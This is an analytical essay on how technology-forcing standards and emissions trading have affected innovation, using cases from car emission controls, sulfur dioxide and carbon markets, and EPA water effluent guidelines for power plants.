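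The converters needed a second regulation because lead in gasoline ruins the catalyst. EPA required large retailers to sell at least one lead-free grade starting in July 1974. Ashford and colleagues report that refiners responded by developing better catalysts for making lead-free gasoline.

Lee and colleagues identified 2,098 patents that companies filed on car emission controls from 1970 to 1998. Filings rose steeply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s. They rose again as Congress and California adopted stricter limits. Both carmakers and their suppliers responded to the 1970 and 1990 laws. From 1978 to 1981, after Congress postponed the standards, higher compliance costs were weakly associated with fewer patents.

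The timing is more convincing than the statistical model. Lee and colleagues measured the strictness of the rules by the estimated cost of control devices, and they assumed that this cost stayed the same from 1970 to 1972, so their measure could vary little in the period for which they report its strongest effect. The decline after the mid-1970s is also ambiguous. The delays may have discouraged research, but companies may also have needed fewer inventions once they had the converter and were preparing to manufacture it.

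### Why airbags took longer

In 1970, the federal highway safety agency also ordered the same carmakers to protect passengers automatically in crashes, with a deadline of July 1973 for front seats. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) report in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976 and then gave up. They say airbags did not return until the late 1980s, largely because customers had become more willing to pay for safety.

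The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the difference to credibility. EPA needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadlines beyond the short suspension the law allowed, while the safety agency could postpone its own. Lee and colleagues object that this neglects how difficult each technology was to develop. But they found that patenting on airbags and seat belts also rose with the cost of complying with safety rules, which suggests that a lack of invention was not the problem. Technology-forcing rules can apparently lead to inventions that firms then decline to install if they expect to escape the deadline.

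### The 1969 antitrust case

In 1969 the federal government sued the three large Detroit carmakers, alleging that they had colluded to suppress emission controls (Hart 2018, *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*). The case led to a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, which did not establish whether the allegation was true. But the companies had an obvious motive to collude, because regulators would have found it hard to argue that a better device was feasible if no carmaker had developed one.

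The decree barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. This made it more likely that one company would break with the others, but it also made EPA's job harder. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, describes an "information vacuum" in which nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. EPA filled it between 1972 and 1975 with its own technical assessments and with hearings on whether to suspend the standards, where carmakers asking for more time had to explain in public what they had tried.

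Suppliers, who stood to profit from a strict limit, also weakened the carmakers' control over what regulators could learn. Hart credits Johnson Matthey, a newcomer to the car industry, with introducing the catalytic converter. Hart cites evidence that joint research can help an industry respond to environmental rules, however, so a ban on shared research has a drawback.

### California's zero-emission mandate

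In 1990, California ordered carmakers to start selling cars that emitted no pollution. No improvement to a gasoline engine could meet that requirement, and carmakers could not produce a compliant car at a reasonable price. California had to scale the mandate back. Hart calls the mandate a good example of overreach and says it led to a decade of lobbying and litigation "but not much new vehicle development."

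Lee, Veloso and Hounshell describe the same program more favorably, saying it led to low-emission and zero-emission vehicles based on radically different technology. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we consider the parts of California's policy separately. Its low-emission standards, which carmakers could meet by improving gasoline cars, became a model for federal rules. The zero-emission requirement also led carmakers to build cars, but these were too expensive for them to comply on schedule.

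Toyota introduced the hybrid Prius in 1997, years before its competitors had anything similar. Hart treats it as an innovative response to regulation, although it still burned gasoline and did not meet the original target. By 2018, a growing number of countries had announced plans to phase out combustion engines. California had therefore predicted the direction of the technology better than its timing. This does not show that the mandate sped up the change, since countries also had industrial reasons to support electric cars.

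### What separated success from retreat

Ashford and colleagues reviewed ten American health and environmental rules and called stringency "the most important factor influencing technological innovation." By a stringent rule they mean one that greatly reduces a hazard, is costly to meet with existing technology or requires a significant technological change. These are quite different things, and some of their cases show why the difference matters:

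| Rule | Could firms comply with existing technology? | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on PCBs, toxic fluids in electrical equipment | No | New fluids for transformers and capacitors |
| Ban on chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans | No | Pump sprays and a carbon dioxide propellant |
| Ban on mercury in oil-based paint | Yes | Existing organic compounds |
| Near-ban on lead in household paint | Yes | Existing pigments and drying agents |
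| Workplace limit on asbestos fibers | Yes | Existing control equipment |

The paint rules were very strict about the hazard but led to little invention, because manufacturers already had substitutes. The asbestos limit was 2 fibers per cubic centimeter of air. Ashford and colleagues argue that a limit of 0.1, the lowest level that instruments could detect, would have encouraged companies to replace asbestos instead of filtering the air. Sweden banned many uses of asbestos, and US firms developed many of the substitutes sold there.

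Outsiders often supplied the new technology. Monsanto, the only American maker of PCBs, left the business, while Dow Corning and General Electric developed the replacement for transformers. Ashford and colleagues admit that their account is somewhat subjective, and ten cases cannot show how often strict rules fail. They treat strict rules as nearly necessary for major innovation, but this does not establish what else a rule needs to produce it.

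The histories of catalysts and zero-emission cars suggest that, besides the limit itself, the most important factor is a technical route that at least some firms consider promising. Germany could cite Japanese power plants as an example, and carmakers had suppliers ready to sell them converters. California had no comparable route to an affordable zero-emission car. Supporting policies such as the lead-free gasoline rule and Germany's tax benefits also helped.

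Firms also have to believe that some version of the limit will survive. The car standards took effect five or six years late, but the interim limits still required most companies to install new equipment. Delaying a limit but keeping interim ones preserves much of the incentive to innovate, whereas the safety agency's delays let carmakers abandon airbags. Ashford and colleagues add that some uncertainty can be useful, because a company that knows exactly what the law will require may do only that.

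### How well regulators forecast technology and cost

Regulators have overestimated the cost of a rule more often than they have underestimated it. *Technology-Based?* (Colburn 2017) cites a review by the economist Winston Harrington and colleagues, who compared forecasts with later costs. Most of the forecasts had ignored the possibility of innovation. Catalysts for power plants and catalytic converters for cars both fit this pattern. Hart says the converters let carmakers comply for much less than they had expected.

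This record is less reassuring than it seems, because researchers can compare forecasts with actual costs only for rules that took effect. If California had enforced its original mandate, the costs might have far exceeded the forecast. A regulator who assumed from past overestimates that every technology will become cheap would eventually set a limit that nobody could afford to meet.

Forecasts of timing have been worse. Carmakers achieved the 90 percent cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but Congress had to give them five or six extra years. California misjudged how soon carmakers could sell an affordable zero-emission car. Both governments set their dates before anyone had demonstrated a complete system in ordinary use. Germany set its nitrogen oxide limit after Japanese plants had demonstrated one, and gave existing plants until 1990 to comply.

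## What emissions trading did for invention

A limit set beyond existing technology can fail because the regulator has to guess what firms will achieve. Emissions pricing does not require the regulator to guess this for each plant, and many economists expected it to encourage more invention than standards do. The first large test was the American market in sulfur dioxide permits, which Congress created in 1990.

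### How the sulfur dioxide market worked

Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, describe a program that took effect in two phases. The 263 dirtiest generating units joined in 1995. In 2000 the program expanded to about 3,200 units under a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

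Existing plants received most of their permits free. Swift (2001), in *Command Without Control*, gives the basic formula. The government multiplied the heat a plant had drawn from its fuel each year in the mid-1980s by 2.5 pounds per million Btu for the first phase and 1.2 pounds for the second. The 1.2-pound figure was the 1971 limit for new coal plants, this time applied as an average across the industry.

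Suppose a plant burned 40 trillion Btu of coal a year and emitted 4 pounds per million Btu, or 80,000 tons. It would receive 50,000 permits a year in the first phase and 24,000 in the second. It could cut its emissions, buy permits or do both, and it could save unused permits for later years. For each ton it emitted without a permit, it would pay a $2,000 fine and have to offset that ton.

### What utilities did

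Most utilities chose cleaner coal. In the first phase, 136 of the 263 units switched or blended fuels, which produced 59 percent of the emission cuts. Utilities put scrubbers on 27 units, which produced another 28 percent.

Before 1990, many in the industry thought existing boilers could take only modest amounts of low-sulfur coal without expensive changes. Once the program began, some plants burned blends with as much as 40 percent low-sulfur coal without significant modification. If the plant in the example got 40 percent of its heat from coal that emits 1 pound per million Btu, its emissions would fall to 56,000 tons, and it would be only 6,000 permits short.

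Swift reports that 30 of the 51 utilities shifted permits among their own plants, but only three bought enough from other companies to emit more than their allocation. Driesen's concern that permit buyers lose their incentive to innovate therefore applied to few companies in these years, though to more individual plants.

### Why permit prices fell below the forecasts

| Date | First-phase price per ton | Second-phase price per ton |
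|---|---|---|
| Industry forecasts, June–July 1991 | $300 to $735 | $500 to $1,000 |
| Industry forecasts, October–November 1991 | $200 to $550 | $300 to $700 |
| First EPA auction, March 1993 | $131 | |
| Later market prices | about $100, rising toward $200 | $200 or less through 2003 |

If the example plant installed a scrubber that removed 90 percent of its sulfur dioxide, it would have 42,000 permits to spare each year in the first phase. At $500 each they would bring in $21 million, but at $131 only $5.5 million. Some utilities canceled their scrubber orders when they saw the lower prices. *New study suggests cap-and-trade results in decreased innovation* (Timmer 2012) puts the canceled orders at more than 3,600 megawatts of generating capacity.

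In 1990, EPA expected the sulfur dioxide trading program to cost $6.1 billion in 2010. By 1998, two research organizations had put that figure at $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion. The estimates fell partly because cheap western coal became available after railroad deregulation. Mines elsewhere responded by opening seams of medium-sulfur coal, and blending let old boilers use more of the cleaner fuel.

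Plants also cut emissions early, emitting about 30 percent less than the first-phase cap allowed. By the end of 1999 they had saved 11.6 million permits, more than the whole industry would receive in a year under the second phase. Anyone planning to sell control equipment could therefore expect low permit prices for years.

Congress had written the cap into the law and had not authorized EPA to tighten it when cuts turned out to be cheap. A fixed cap can thus become outdated, much as a technology-based standard can. Chan and colleagues describe one remedy, a minimum price in the permit auctions, which would have automatically reduced the supply of permits. EPA tried to lower the cap through a new rule in 2005, and permit prices rose in anticipation. A court ruled against that approach in 2008. After EPA designed a replacement that did not use the original permits, their price fell to nearly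 zero.

### The fall in patents

Margaret Taylor, who had earlier traced the history of scrubbers, examined the effect on invention in *Innovation Under Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2012). She studied the sulfur dioxide market and a market in nitrogen oxide permits that northeastern and mid-Atlantic states opened in 1999. Her slides in *On Innovation Decision Science* (2018) show the design. She counted patents in four groups:

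- treating exhaust gas to remove sulfur dioxide
- removing sulfur before combustion
- treating exhaust gas to remove nitrogen oxides
- changing combustion so that it produces less nitrogen oxide

Taylor then compared three periods: ordinary regulation, the years between the adoption of trading and the first market prices, and trading itself. According to Berkeley Lab, where she is a researcher, patenting peaked before governments adopted the programs and dropped once the markets opened, reaching lows not seen since national regulation of the two pollutants began in 1970. The decline affected technologies with a wide range of costs, according to the abstract quoted in Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven’t stimulated innovation* (2012).

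Taylor attributes the decline to permit prices that were lower than expected. An inventor working on a device that removed sulfur dioxide for $250 a ton could have expected customers at the prices forecast in mid-1991, but would have had none at $131. A successful invention can also lower the permit price as it spreads. Scotchmer points out in *Cap-and-Trade, Emissions Taxes, and Innovation* that this would not happen under a tax. We therefore can't infer much from Taylor's results about how inventors would respond to a tax.

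Taylor had no comparison group of similar plants without trading, so trading may not have caused the decline in patenting. Popp found that scrubber patents peaked before permit trading began, so the decline may have started for other reasons. By 2001, according to Swift, virtually all new power plants burned gas, so the market for coal equipment would probably have shrunk under a standard too. But the two permit markets opened four years apart, and patenting fell after each opening, which makes coincidence less convincing.

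Grist's *Does cap and trade produce technological innovation* argues that the caps were too weak, and that a stricter cap would have raised prices and encouraged more invention. That is probably true, but the sulfur dioxide cap did not look weak when Congress chose it. Chan and colleagues recount that White House officials expected costs to start rising steeply at a cut of seven or eight million tons. President George H. W. Bush chose ten million, the most ambitious of his three options. The cap turned out to be weak because the forecasts overstated the cost of cutting emissions, an error that regulators also often make when they write standards.

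Taylor argues that less invention can still be a loss when existing methods do the job cheaply, because governments usually need to tighten their targets later but seldom do so without evidence that industry can comply. This argument has some force for sulfur dioxide. Researchers later valued the program's benefits at around $50 billion a year, mostly from reducing fine particles that harm health, a benefit the program's designers had not considered. A tighter cap would have been worthwhile, and new technology might have made it easier to pass.

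### Improvements that patents miss

Burtraw (2000), in *Innovation Under the Tradable Sulfur Dioxide Emission Permits Program*, argues that innovation accounted for much of the program's savings but seldom involved patentable discoveries. Power companies and their fuel suppliers improved their processes, and firms and regulators changed how they organized compliance. Burtraw found that the cost of cutting one more ton of sulfur dioxide was less than half what most analysts had assumed. He accepts that some of these improvements were already under way, but thinks the program sped them up and let utilities take full advantage of them.

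Swift gives examples from the coal industry. Plants experimented with coal blends, railroads invested in new capacity and competed to carry the coal, and coal prices began to reflect sulfur content. Calel instead classifies blending as adopting an existing method. Both descriptions are reasonable. Engineers learned something when they found that an old boiler could run on 40 percent low-sulfur coal, even if nobody could patent the finding. But this kind of learning was unlikely to lead to a technology for much deeper emissions cuts.

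Trading also made scrubbers cheaper because they no longer had to be as reliable. A scrubber built for the 90 percent rule had to achieve the required removal continuously, so plants typically bought a backup module in case one failed. Under trading, a plant could use permits to cover the extra emissions during a breakdown. This may help explain why Lange and Bellas found a single drop in scrubber costs soon after 1990, rather than a steady decline.

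Many of these savings came from letting plants choose their method, which a standard can also do. Swift compares estimates of the annual cost of the same sulfur dioxide cut under different rules:

| Rule | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Required scrubbers | $7 billion |
| Required percentage removal | $4.5 billion |
| Emissions cap without trading | $2.5 billion |
| Emissions cap with trading | $1.2 billion |

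On these figures, more than three quarters of the saving from replacing required scrubbers with a permit market would come without any permit trading. A performance standard that let plants choose their coal might therefore have encouraged much of the blending and cheaper rail transport that Burtraw and Swift describe.

Moore (2004), a former counsel to the Senate's environment committee, is much more critical in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*. He argues that better ways to transport low-sulfur coal brought no extra environmental benefit, because the cap already fixed total emissions. He would have preferred plants that turn coal into gas before burning it, which can cut several pollutants at once. Utilities had built only two since 1990, both with federal subsidies. But neither a sulfur dioxide permit nor a sulfur dioxide standard rewards cuts in mercury or nitrogen oxides, and cheap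 natural gas plants would have made coal gasification hard to sell under either rule.

### Two rules for the same power plants

The 1990 law allows a closer comparison because it regulated two pollutants from largely the same boilers in different ways. It capped sulfur dioxide emissions but required EPA to set emission-rate limits for nitrogen oxides based on low-NOx burners, the cheaper alternative to catalysts.

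| | Sulfur dioxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | National cap with tradable permits | Emission-rate limits |
| Units in the first phase | 263 | 265 |
| Main response | Cleaner coal at 136 units, scrubbers at 27 | Low-NOx burners at 178 units |
| Emissions compared with the requirement | About 30 percent below the cap | 11 percent below the limits |

Under the cap, plants went further beyond the requirement, but this was partly because they were saving permits for the second phase. They later used many of those permits, and emissions in 2001 were 1.65 million tons above the cap. The nitrogen oxide limits were also fairly flexible, since most companies could average emissions across their boilers.

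Swift, who favored replacing emission-rate standards with caps, found that innovation made burners cheaper for two types of boiler but not for a third. He also found that the limits gave plants no reason to improve after the compliance date. His clearest example is cyclone boilers, which burn coal in a swirling stream of air. Without controls they emit about 1.5 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million Btu, and EPA set their limit at 0.86. The industry then found a cheap way to go far below the limit, but plants gained nothing by using it. The 90 percent rule for scrubbers likewise encouraged research into cheaper compliance but gave plants no reason to make deeper cuts.

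The northeastern states provide a before-and-after comparison. From 1995, they required plants to use reasonably available controls, and most added burners or adjusted the air supply. In 1999, nine of these states introduced a cap that required 912 units to cut emissions 55 to 65 percent below their 1990 level. Of the 142 coal units, 126 found cuts of up to 30 percent just by changing how they operated, although many people had expected plants to need catalysts. Permits that had sold for $3,000 to $7,000 a ton soon fell below $1,000.

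Plants had apparently not made these cheap cuts under the earlier standards. But the cap was also much stricter than those standards, so a tighter standard might have led operators to make the same changes. A permit price, however, rewards even small improvements at plants that already comply.

### Leaded gasoline and other early markets

In the 1980s, the EPA let refiners trade rights to add lead to gasoline while it phased lead out. Refiners used lead to raise the fuel's octane rating, which measures how well it resists igniting too early in an engine. The main substitute for lead was isomerization, which rearranges fuel molecules into shapes with a higher octane rating.

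*Adopt or Innovate* (Calel 2020) summarizes research on this program by Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell. Many refiners installed isomerization equipment, but the equipment did not become much cheaper, and no noteworthy new technology appeared. EPA had designed the program to encourage refiners to adopt a known method, so this was not really a failure.

Markets in ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons had a similar history. An affordable replacement already existed when governments set up these markets in the late 1980s, and any technical advances industry still needed came from earlier investments. Calel concludes that trading programs have mainly encouraged firms to adopt existing technology. He explains that the programs usually covered pollutants that governments had long regulated in other ways, so good methods were already available. The sulfur dioxide market, for example, spread equipment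 that engineers had improved during two decades of standards.

### Carbon markets in Europe and China

Fewer mature technologies were available for cutting carbon dioxide when the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. The market covered only large plants, and Calel used this to measure its effect. For example, it covered paper mills that could produce more than 20 tonnes a day, so a company with several smaller mills could stay out even if it was just as large overall as one that was covered. From records of about six million British firms, he matched 403 that had plants in the market with 446 that did not but were similar in size, industry, past patenting and regulatory history.

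The regulated firms each filed an average of about 0.4 more low-carbon patents a year, which raised the group's total by 25 percent. They also spent an estimated 32 percent more on low-carbon research. But Calel found no sign that they had cut their carbon dioxide emissions per pound of revenue, his measure of adoption. He suggests that firms saw little point in installing equipment that might soon become obsolete, especially while the cap was loose and they expected it to tighten.

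Calel calls the evidence statistically weak. Most firms never patented anything low-carbon, and his low-carbon research figures come from just 48 firms. When he matched firms within narrower industries, the effect fell to about 0.16 patents a year and was no longer statistically significant. He also compared the carbon market with Britain's other climate policies, including a tax on business energy use, rather than with a standard of similar strictness.

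*The effect of carbon price on low carbon innovation* (2023) reports that in the countries participating in Europe's carbon market, low-carbon technologies rose from about 5 percent of patents in the 1990s to more than 11 percent in 2011, then fell to 9 percent by 2018. These Europe-wide figures cannot show whether emissions trading caused the rise, because oil prices and public research spending also rose sharply in the market's early years, and either could have encouraged the same inventions.

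China opened seven regional carbon markets in 2013 and 2014. *Low-carbon innovation induced by emissions trading in China* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2019) used a similar matching method and estimated that the markets raised low-carbon patenting by regulated firms by 5 to 10 percent. Firms in markets with higher permit prices did not patent more. Prices were low, averaging less than $10 a ton in every market, and firms in four of the seven markets traded very few permits.

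How regional governments allocated permits seemed to matter more. Some firms received a fixed number in advance, while others received more permits when they produced more. The second method is much like a tradable standard for emissions per unit of output. Zhu and colleagues found a significant increase in patenting only among firms with fixed allocations. This fits Montero's theoretical result that limits per unit of output give firms in competitive markets less reason to do research. However, the governments usually chose the allocation method by industry, so differences between industries may explain part of the result.

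Large firms outside the Chinese markets also filed more low-carbon patents if their industries were likely to join later, while small firms in those industries showed no significant change. The large firms had no permits to buy or sell, so they were probably preparing for future regulation. This fits Vollebergh's argument about expected stricter limits.

### Does the type of rule matter more than its strictness?

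Evidence from environmental policy more broadly is more favorable to prices than evidence from the early permit markets. Calel cites broad evidence that regulation and higher energy prices lead to invention, and Zhu and colleagues cite a similar finding for carbon taxes. A market with cheap permits and an easily met cap is therefore a poor test of how a high and lasting price would affect invention. For the same reason, it would be unfair to judge technology-based standards only by rules that existing equipment could easily meet.

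A fair test would take similar plants, require the same total emissions cut from each group, and give one group a fixed limit and the other a price. Governments rarely create these conditions, because they tend to apply one rule to a whole industry and usually demand larger cuts when they replace a standard with a permit market. Plants also enter the new market with whatever technology the old standard encouraged, so a drop in patents may only mean that inventors had already solved the easier problems. Size thresholds and regional pilots allow better comparisons, but firms outside the European and Chinese markets still had to follow other climate policies. Calel recommends that governments survey the fuel use and research spending of both covered and uncovered firms before a new program begins.

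## Water standards that were not revised as treatment improved

A fixed limit gives plants a reason to buy cleaner equipment only if they expect the regulator to tighten it. Congress tried to create that expectation for water pollution. The Clean Water Act requires EPA to review its effluent guidelines every year and the resulting discharge limits at least every five years, and to revise both "if appropriate." But EPA has left many of them unchanged for decades. For example, it based its 1982 limits for power plants on settling ponds and did not replace them until 2015.

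### How revision should create demand

The cycle begins when a plant or an equipment maker shows that a better treatment works. EPA finds it during a review, decides the industry can afford it, and calculates a new limit from the treatment's measured performance. State agencies, which issue most discharge permits, then write the new limit into each plant's permit. Plants that can't meet it have to buy the treatment or find something as good. Equipment makers who have seen this happen have a reason to start on the next improvement.

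The reward depends heavily on how long the cycle takes. Suppose a company could develop a treatment that cuts discharges to half the current limit but costs more to run. Plants that already comply won't buy it, so the company has to wait for a stricter limit, which would bring it $100 million. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, that income is worth $71 million today if EPA acts in 5 years, but only about $11 million if EPA takes 33 years, the gap between the two power-plant rules. A $30 million research program would make sense only in the first case. Even $11 million is optimistic, because a US patent lasts about 20 years, and competitors could copy the treatment before anyone had to buy it.

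An old limit still leaves plants some incentive to innovate. A cheaper way of meeting it saves money each year, as cheaper scrubbing did under the 90 percent rule. Some plants also face stricter limits than the national ones, because permit writers are supposed to tighten limits where a river would otherwise fail its state's quality standards.

### What EPA looks for in its reviews

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most industries never get past the first stage of the cycle. GAO's *Water Pollution* (2012) traces this to EPA's decision in 2003 to screen industries only by the hazard of their discharges. A strategy EPA had drafted the year before also took account of available treatment technology. Under it, staff would read trade publications, attend conferences and consult permit writers, but they soon concluded that this took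 far more work than expected. Around the same time, EPA cut the program's staff by about 40 percent.

In each round, EPA multiplies the pounds of each pollutant by a factor for its toxicity, adds up the results for each industry, and ranks the industries. The top industries that together account for 95 percent of the total can get a closer review. EPA doesn't study what treatment is available until that stage. The other industries wait for the next round, however much their treatment options have improved.

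This ranking is a poor guide to where a new limit would help most. For example, an industry that discharges 1,000 toxicity-weighted pounds ranks above one that discharges 100. But if the best new treatment would remove another 2 percent of the first industry's discharge and 60 percent of the second's, revising the first guideline would keep 20 pounds out of the water, while revising the second would keep out 60.

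One very large polluter can also keep other industries from getting a closer review. Power plants alone made up as much as 73 percent of the total in some years, leaving 27 percent for all other industries. The lowest-ranked industries could produce 5 of those 27 points, almost a fifth, without any of them getting a closer review. When EPA took power plants out of the ranking in 2010, the number of industries in the top group rose from between 10 and 13 in earlier years to 21.

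From 2003 to 2010, 35 of the 57 industries with guidelines were outside the top group in all four rounds. EPA gave 12 industries a closer review, which took three to four years on average. It decided to revise the limits for power plants and to write new ones for dental offices and for companies that extract methane from coal seams, and it made no changes for the other nine.

A decision not to revise is sometimes reasonable. For instance, EPA looked at ways of removing metals from paper-mill wastewater and found that some worked only at particular sites. But EPA did not check for better treatment in the 35 industries that never reached a closer review. GAO surveyed state permit officials, and for nine of these industries, including electroplating and metal finishing, at least one official said that the industry posed a significant risk and that better treatment was available. Officials said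 the metal-finishing guideline reflected processes that factories no longer used. State officials also said that the guideline for battery makers, last revised in 1986, did not address wastewater from making lithium batteries. These are opinions, and GAO did not consider the survey representative of all industries and states, but they come from people who write the permits.

Under this system, developing a better treatment does not make EPA more likely to review the industry. This removes much of the reward for equipment makers, though it also weakens the ratchet effect for factories that reveal a cleaner method.

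EPA began collecting research on treatment technology in 2011. It agreed in principle with two of GAO's recommendations and said it lacked the resources to carry out another.

### How old the guidelines are

According to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Outdated Federal Water Pollution Control Standards*, EPA last updated 40 of its 59 guidelines at least 30 years ago, and 17 of those date from the 1970s. The project is an advocacy group that sued EPA over seven of the guidelines:

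| Industry | Last update | Examples of what the guideline leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inorganic chemicals | 1984 | Nitrogen, dioxins |
| Plastics molding | 1984 | Phthalates, PFAS |
| Oil refining | 1985 | Selenium, benzene, mercury |
| Fertilizer | 1986 | Selenium, zinc |
| Metal smelting | 1990 | Stormwater |
| Organic chemicals and plastics | 1993 | Small plastic pellets |
| Pesticides | 1998 | Nitrogen |

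The omissions may matter more for innovation than the dates. If a guideline limits a pollutant, even loosely, a cheaper way of removing it has some value to every plant. But plants have no national limit to meet for a pollutant the guideline omits, so a new way of removing it has no guaranteed market, however cheap it is.

The number of old guidelines depends on what counts as an update. GAO lists sixteen guidelines from the 1970s as last revised in 1995, but warns that a revision may change only part of a guideline. Some revisions affect only testing methods. A guideline can therefore have a fairly recent revision date and still contain limits from the 1970s.

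A guideline's age also matters less in some industries. Two of the oldest guidelines cover asbestos manufacturing and photographic processing, where stricter limits would probably achieve little today. In other industries, treatment may not have improved enough to justify a new rule. To show that an old limit is holding back better treatment, we need to know what treatment was available and whether plants used it. The power-plant case provides some of that information.

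### Settling ponds at power plants

Scrubbers reduced sulfur dioxide in the air but created a new kind of wastewater, which contains toxic metals such as mercury and selenium. Plants also used water to flush ash out of their boilers. When EPA revised its power-plant guidelines in 1982, it used the settling pond, where particles sink to the bottom, as its reference technology. Dissolved metals don't sink, so much of the selenium and some of the mercury flow out with the water.

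The Fifth Circuit's *Southwestern Electric Power Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2019) recounts how EPA eventually replaced those limits. By then, power plants produced about 30 percent of the toxic pollutants that all regulated industries discharged into surface waters. EPA began a study in 2005, proposed new limits in 2013, received more than 200,000 comments and issued the final rule in November 2015. It chose a reference technology for each waste stream:

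| Waste stream | Reference technology in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Scrubber wastewater | Chemical precipitation and biological treatment |
| Water used to move fly ash | Dry handling |
| Water used to move bottom ash | Dry handling or reuse in a closed loop |
| Wastewater from mercury controls | Dry handling |
| Wastewater from turning coal into gas | Evaporation |
| Leachate | Settling ponds |

In chemical precipitation, operators add chemicals that turn dissolved metals into solids, which they can filter out. Biological treatment uses bacteria to remove pollutants such as selenium and nitrates. Dry handling avoids most of the problem by moving fly ash with air instead of water, so the plant has no ash water to treat.

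EPA kept the 1982 technology for leachate, the liquid that seeps through a landfill or out of a pond, and for "legacy" wastewater, which plants had generated before their deadline for the new limits. This covered a lot of water, as the average plant used more than 2.7 billion gallons to move fly ash in 2008.

EPA gave several reasons for these exceptions. Legacy wastewater was already wet, so dry handling could not help. Plants had often mixed several kinds of wastewater in one pond, and EPA said it lacked the data to know whether newer treatments would work on the mixture. It also worried that stricter limits on unmixed scrubber wastewater would encourage plants to mix it with other waste or empty their ponds before the deadline. For leachate, EPA said that commenters had not supplied the information it needed. It also said that leachate was a small part of the industry's pollution, but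 that part was still more toxic than everything the coal mining industry discharged.

Environmental groups challenged both exceptions, and the Fifth Circuit struck them down in April 2019. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan compared EPA's choice of ponds for legacy wastewater to Apple unveiling a new iMac that turned out to be a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. The court relied heavily on EPA's own finding that ponds were "largely ineffective" against toxic pollutants, and reasoned that EPA could not reasonably find that and also call ponds the best available technology.

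When limits are derived from working equipment, a better method can be in use for years without leading to a stricter limit if nobody gives the regulator good measurements of how well it works. In this case, EPA acknowledged that several plants were already treating mixed wastewater with chemical precipitation, but said it did not have the data it needed from them.

### Did treatment stop improving?

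EPA reported in 2015 that, in the 33 years since it last revised the limits, plants had increasingly adopted more effective treatments, which had become affordable and widely available. Many other plants still used only ponds, which were enough to comply with the national guideline. Some of the plants that adopted better treatment may have done so because of state permits, which can be stricter.

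Innovation in power-plant wastewater treatment therefore continued under the old limit, but many owners avoided paying for better methods while the law accepted ponds. This is good evidence that an outdated standard can delay the spread of a better method, but much weaker evidence about its effect on invention. Equipment makers might have developed these treatments sooner, or found better ones, if they had expected EPA to revise the limits every five or ten years. But they might also have produced much the same inventions for other customers, such as cities or foreign power plants.

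GAO and the courts were examining how EPA had done its job, and they did not count patents or measure research spending, so their records contain little direct evidence on invention. *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Rules Setting Best Available Technology Limits* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2015) reports that most accounts of technology-based water standards present a mixed picture.

A researcher could try to measure how revising a guideline affects invention by comparing industries just above EPA's 95 percent cutoff with those just below it, much as Calel used size thresholds in Europe's carbon market. But this comparison might miss even a large effect, because a higher ranking seldom led to a stricter limit. It is also hard to assign a patent to one guideline, because a treatment that removes selenium can be useful in several industries. Records of when each plant installed new equipment would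 be easier to interpret, though they would measure diffusion instead of invention.

### New limits and later deadlines

The 2015 rule did not give equipment makers a settled market. Harvard EELP's *Power Plant Effluent Limits*, a timeline from the university's environmental law program, shows how often EPA changed course:

| Date | What EPA did |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | Set new limits for most waste streams |
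| September 2017 | Delayed major parts of the rule by two years, to November 2020 |
| August 2020 | Gave plants more time and exempted those closing or switching to gas by 2028 |
| April 2024 | Set zero-discharge limits, with a final deadline of December 2029 |
| December 2025 | Extended the deadlines in the 2024 rule |
| May 2026 | Proposed to revise the limits for some leachate |

The 2024 rule, the strictest, required plants to eliminate discharges of scrubber wastewater, bottom-ash water and leachate, though plants retiring by 2034 could follow older standards. Earthjustice's *EPA Finalized New Wastewater Treatment Standards for Coal-fired Power Plants* reports that EPA added the zero-discharge requirement for leachate in response to comments from Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and its partners. In 2015, EPA had left leachate to settling ponds, saying that commenters had not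 provided enough information. Outsiders who know enough about the technology can apparently supply the information EPA needs to revise a standard.

According to its December 2025 fact sheet, EPA moved the zero-discharge deadline to the end of 2034 and gave existing plants until the end of 2031 to assess how they might comply and keep operating (EPA 2025). One reason it gave was supply chain risks for treatment technologies. Delay can worsen those risks, because suppliers are less likely to expand production when their customers can put off ordering. An equipment maker may now have to wait until 2031 to learn how many plants intend to upgrade. Harvard EELP notes that EPA was also considering changes to the 2024 limits.

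Even with these delays, plants faced stricter limits than the 1982 rules had set. In 2021, EPA said it would enforce the 2015 and 2020 limits while it wrote stricter ones. The existing limits already required more than a settling pond for the main waste streams, so plants still had to install some new equipment, as with the interim standards for cars. The uncertainty mainly affects companies that sell the more advanced systems needed for zero discharge.

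The May 2026 proposal covers "unmanaged" leachate, which EPA's *Steam Electric Power Generating Effluent Guidelines* (2026) describes as water leaking from landfills or ponds that contain coal waste. EPA offered several options based on different known technologies. Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Power Plant Effluent Limitation Guidelines and Standards* reports that EPA estimated the revision would save between $446 million and $1.09 billion a year.

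Courts have not settled the dispute over the 2024 limits. The Eighth Circuit refused to suspend them in October 2024, but in February 2026 it put the case on hold until 30 days after EPA publishes a final leachate rule. EPA told the court it expected to issue that rule by the end of 2026. Environmental groups have separately challenged the deadline extension, and the Second Circuit is handling those cases.

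### Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA

For most old guidelines, EPA has not begun writing a new limit or arguing about its deadline. In January 2023, it published a plan that left the seven guidelines in the earlier table unchanged, and environmental organizations sued. The Ninth Circuit's *Waterkeeper Alliance v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) describes how EPA ranked industries by their pollution and dropped six of the seven without considering whether treatment had improved. This was the main defect GAO had criticized in EPA's screening process in 2012.

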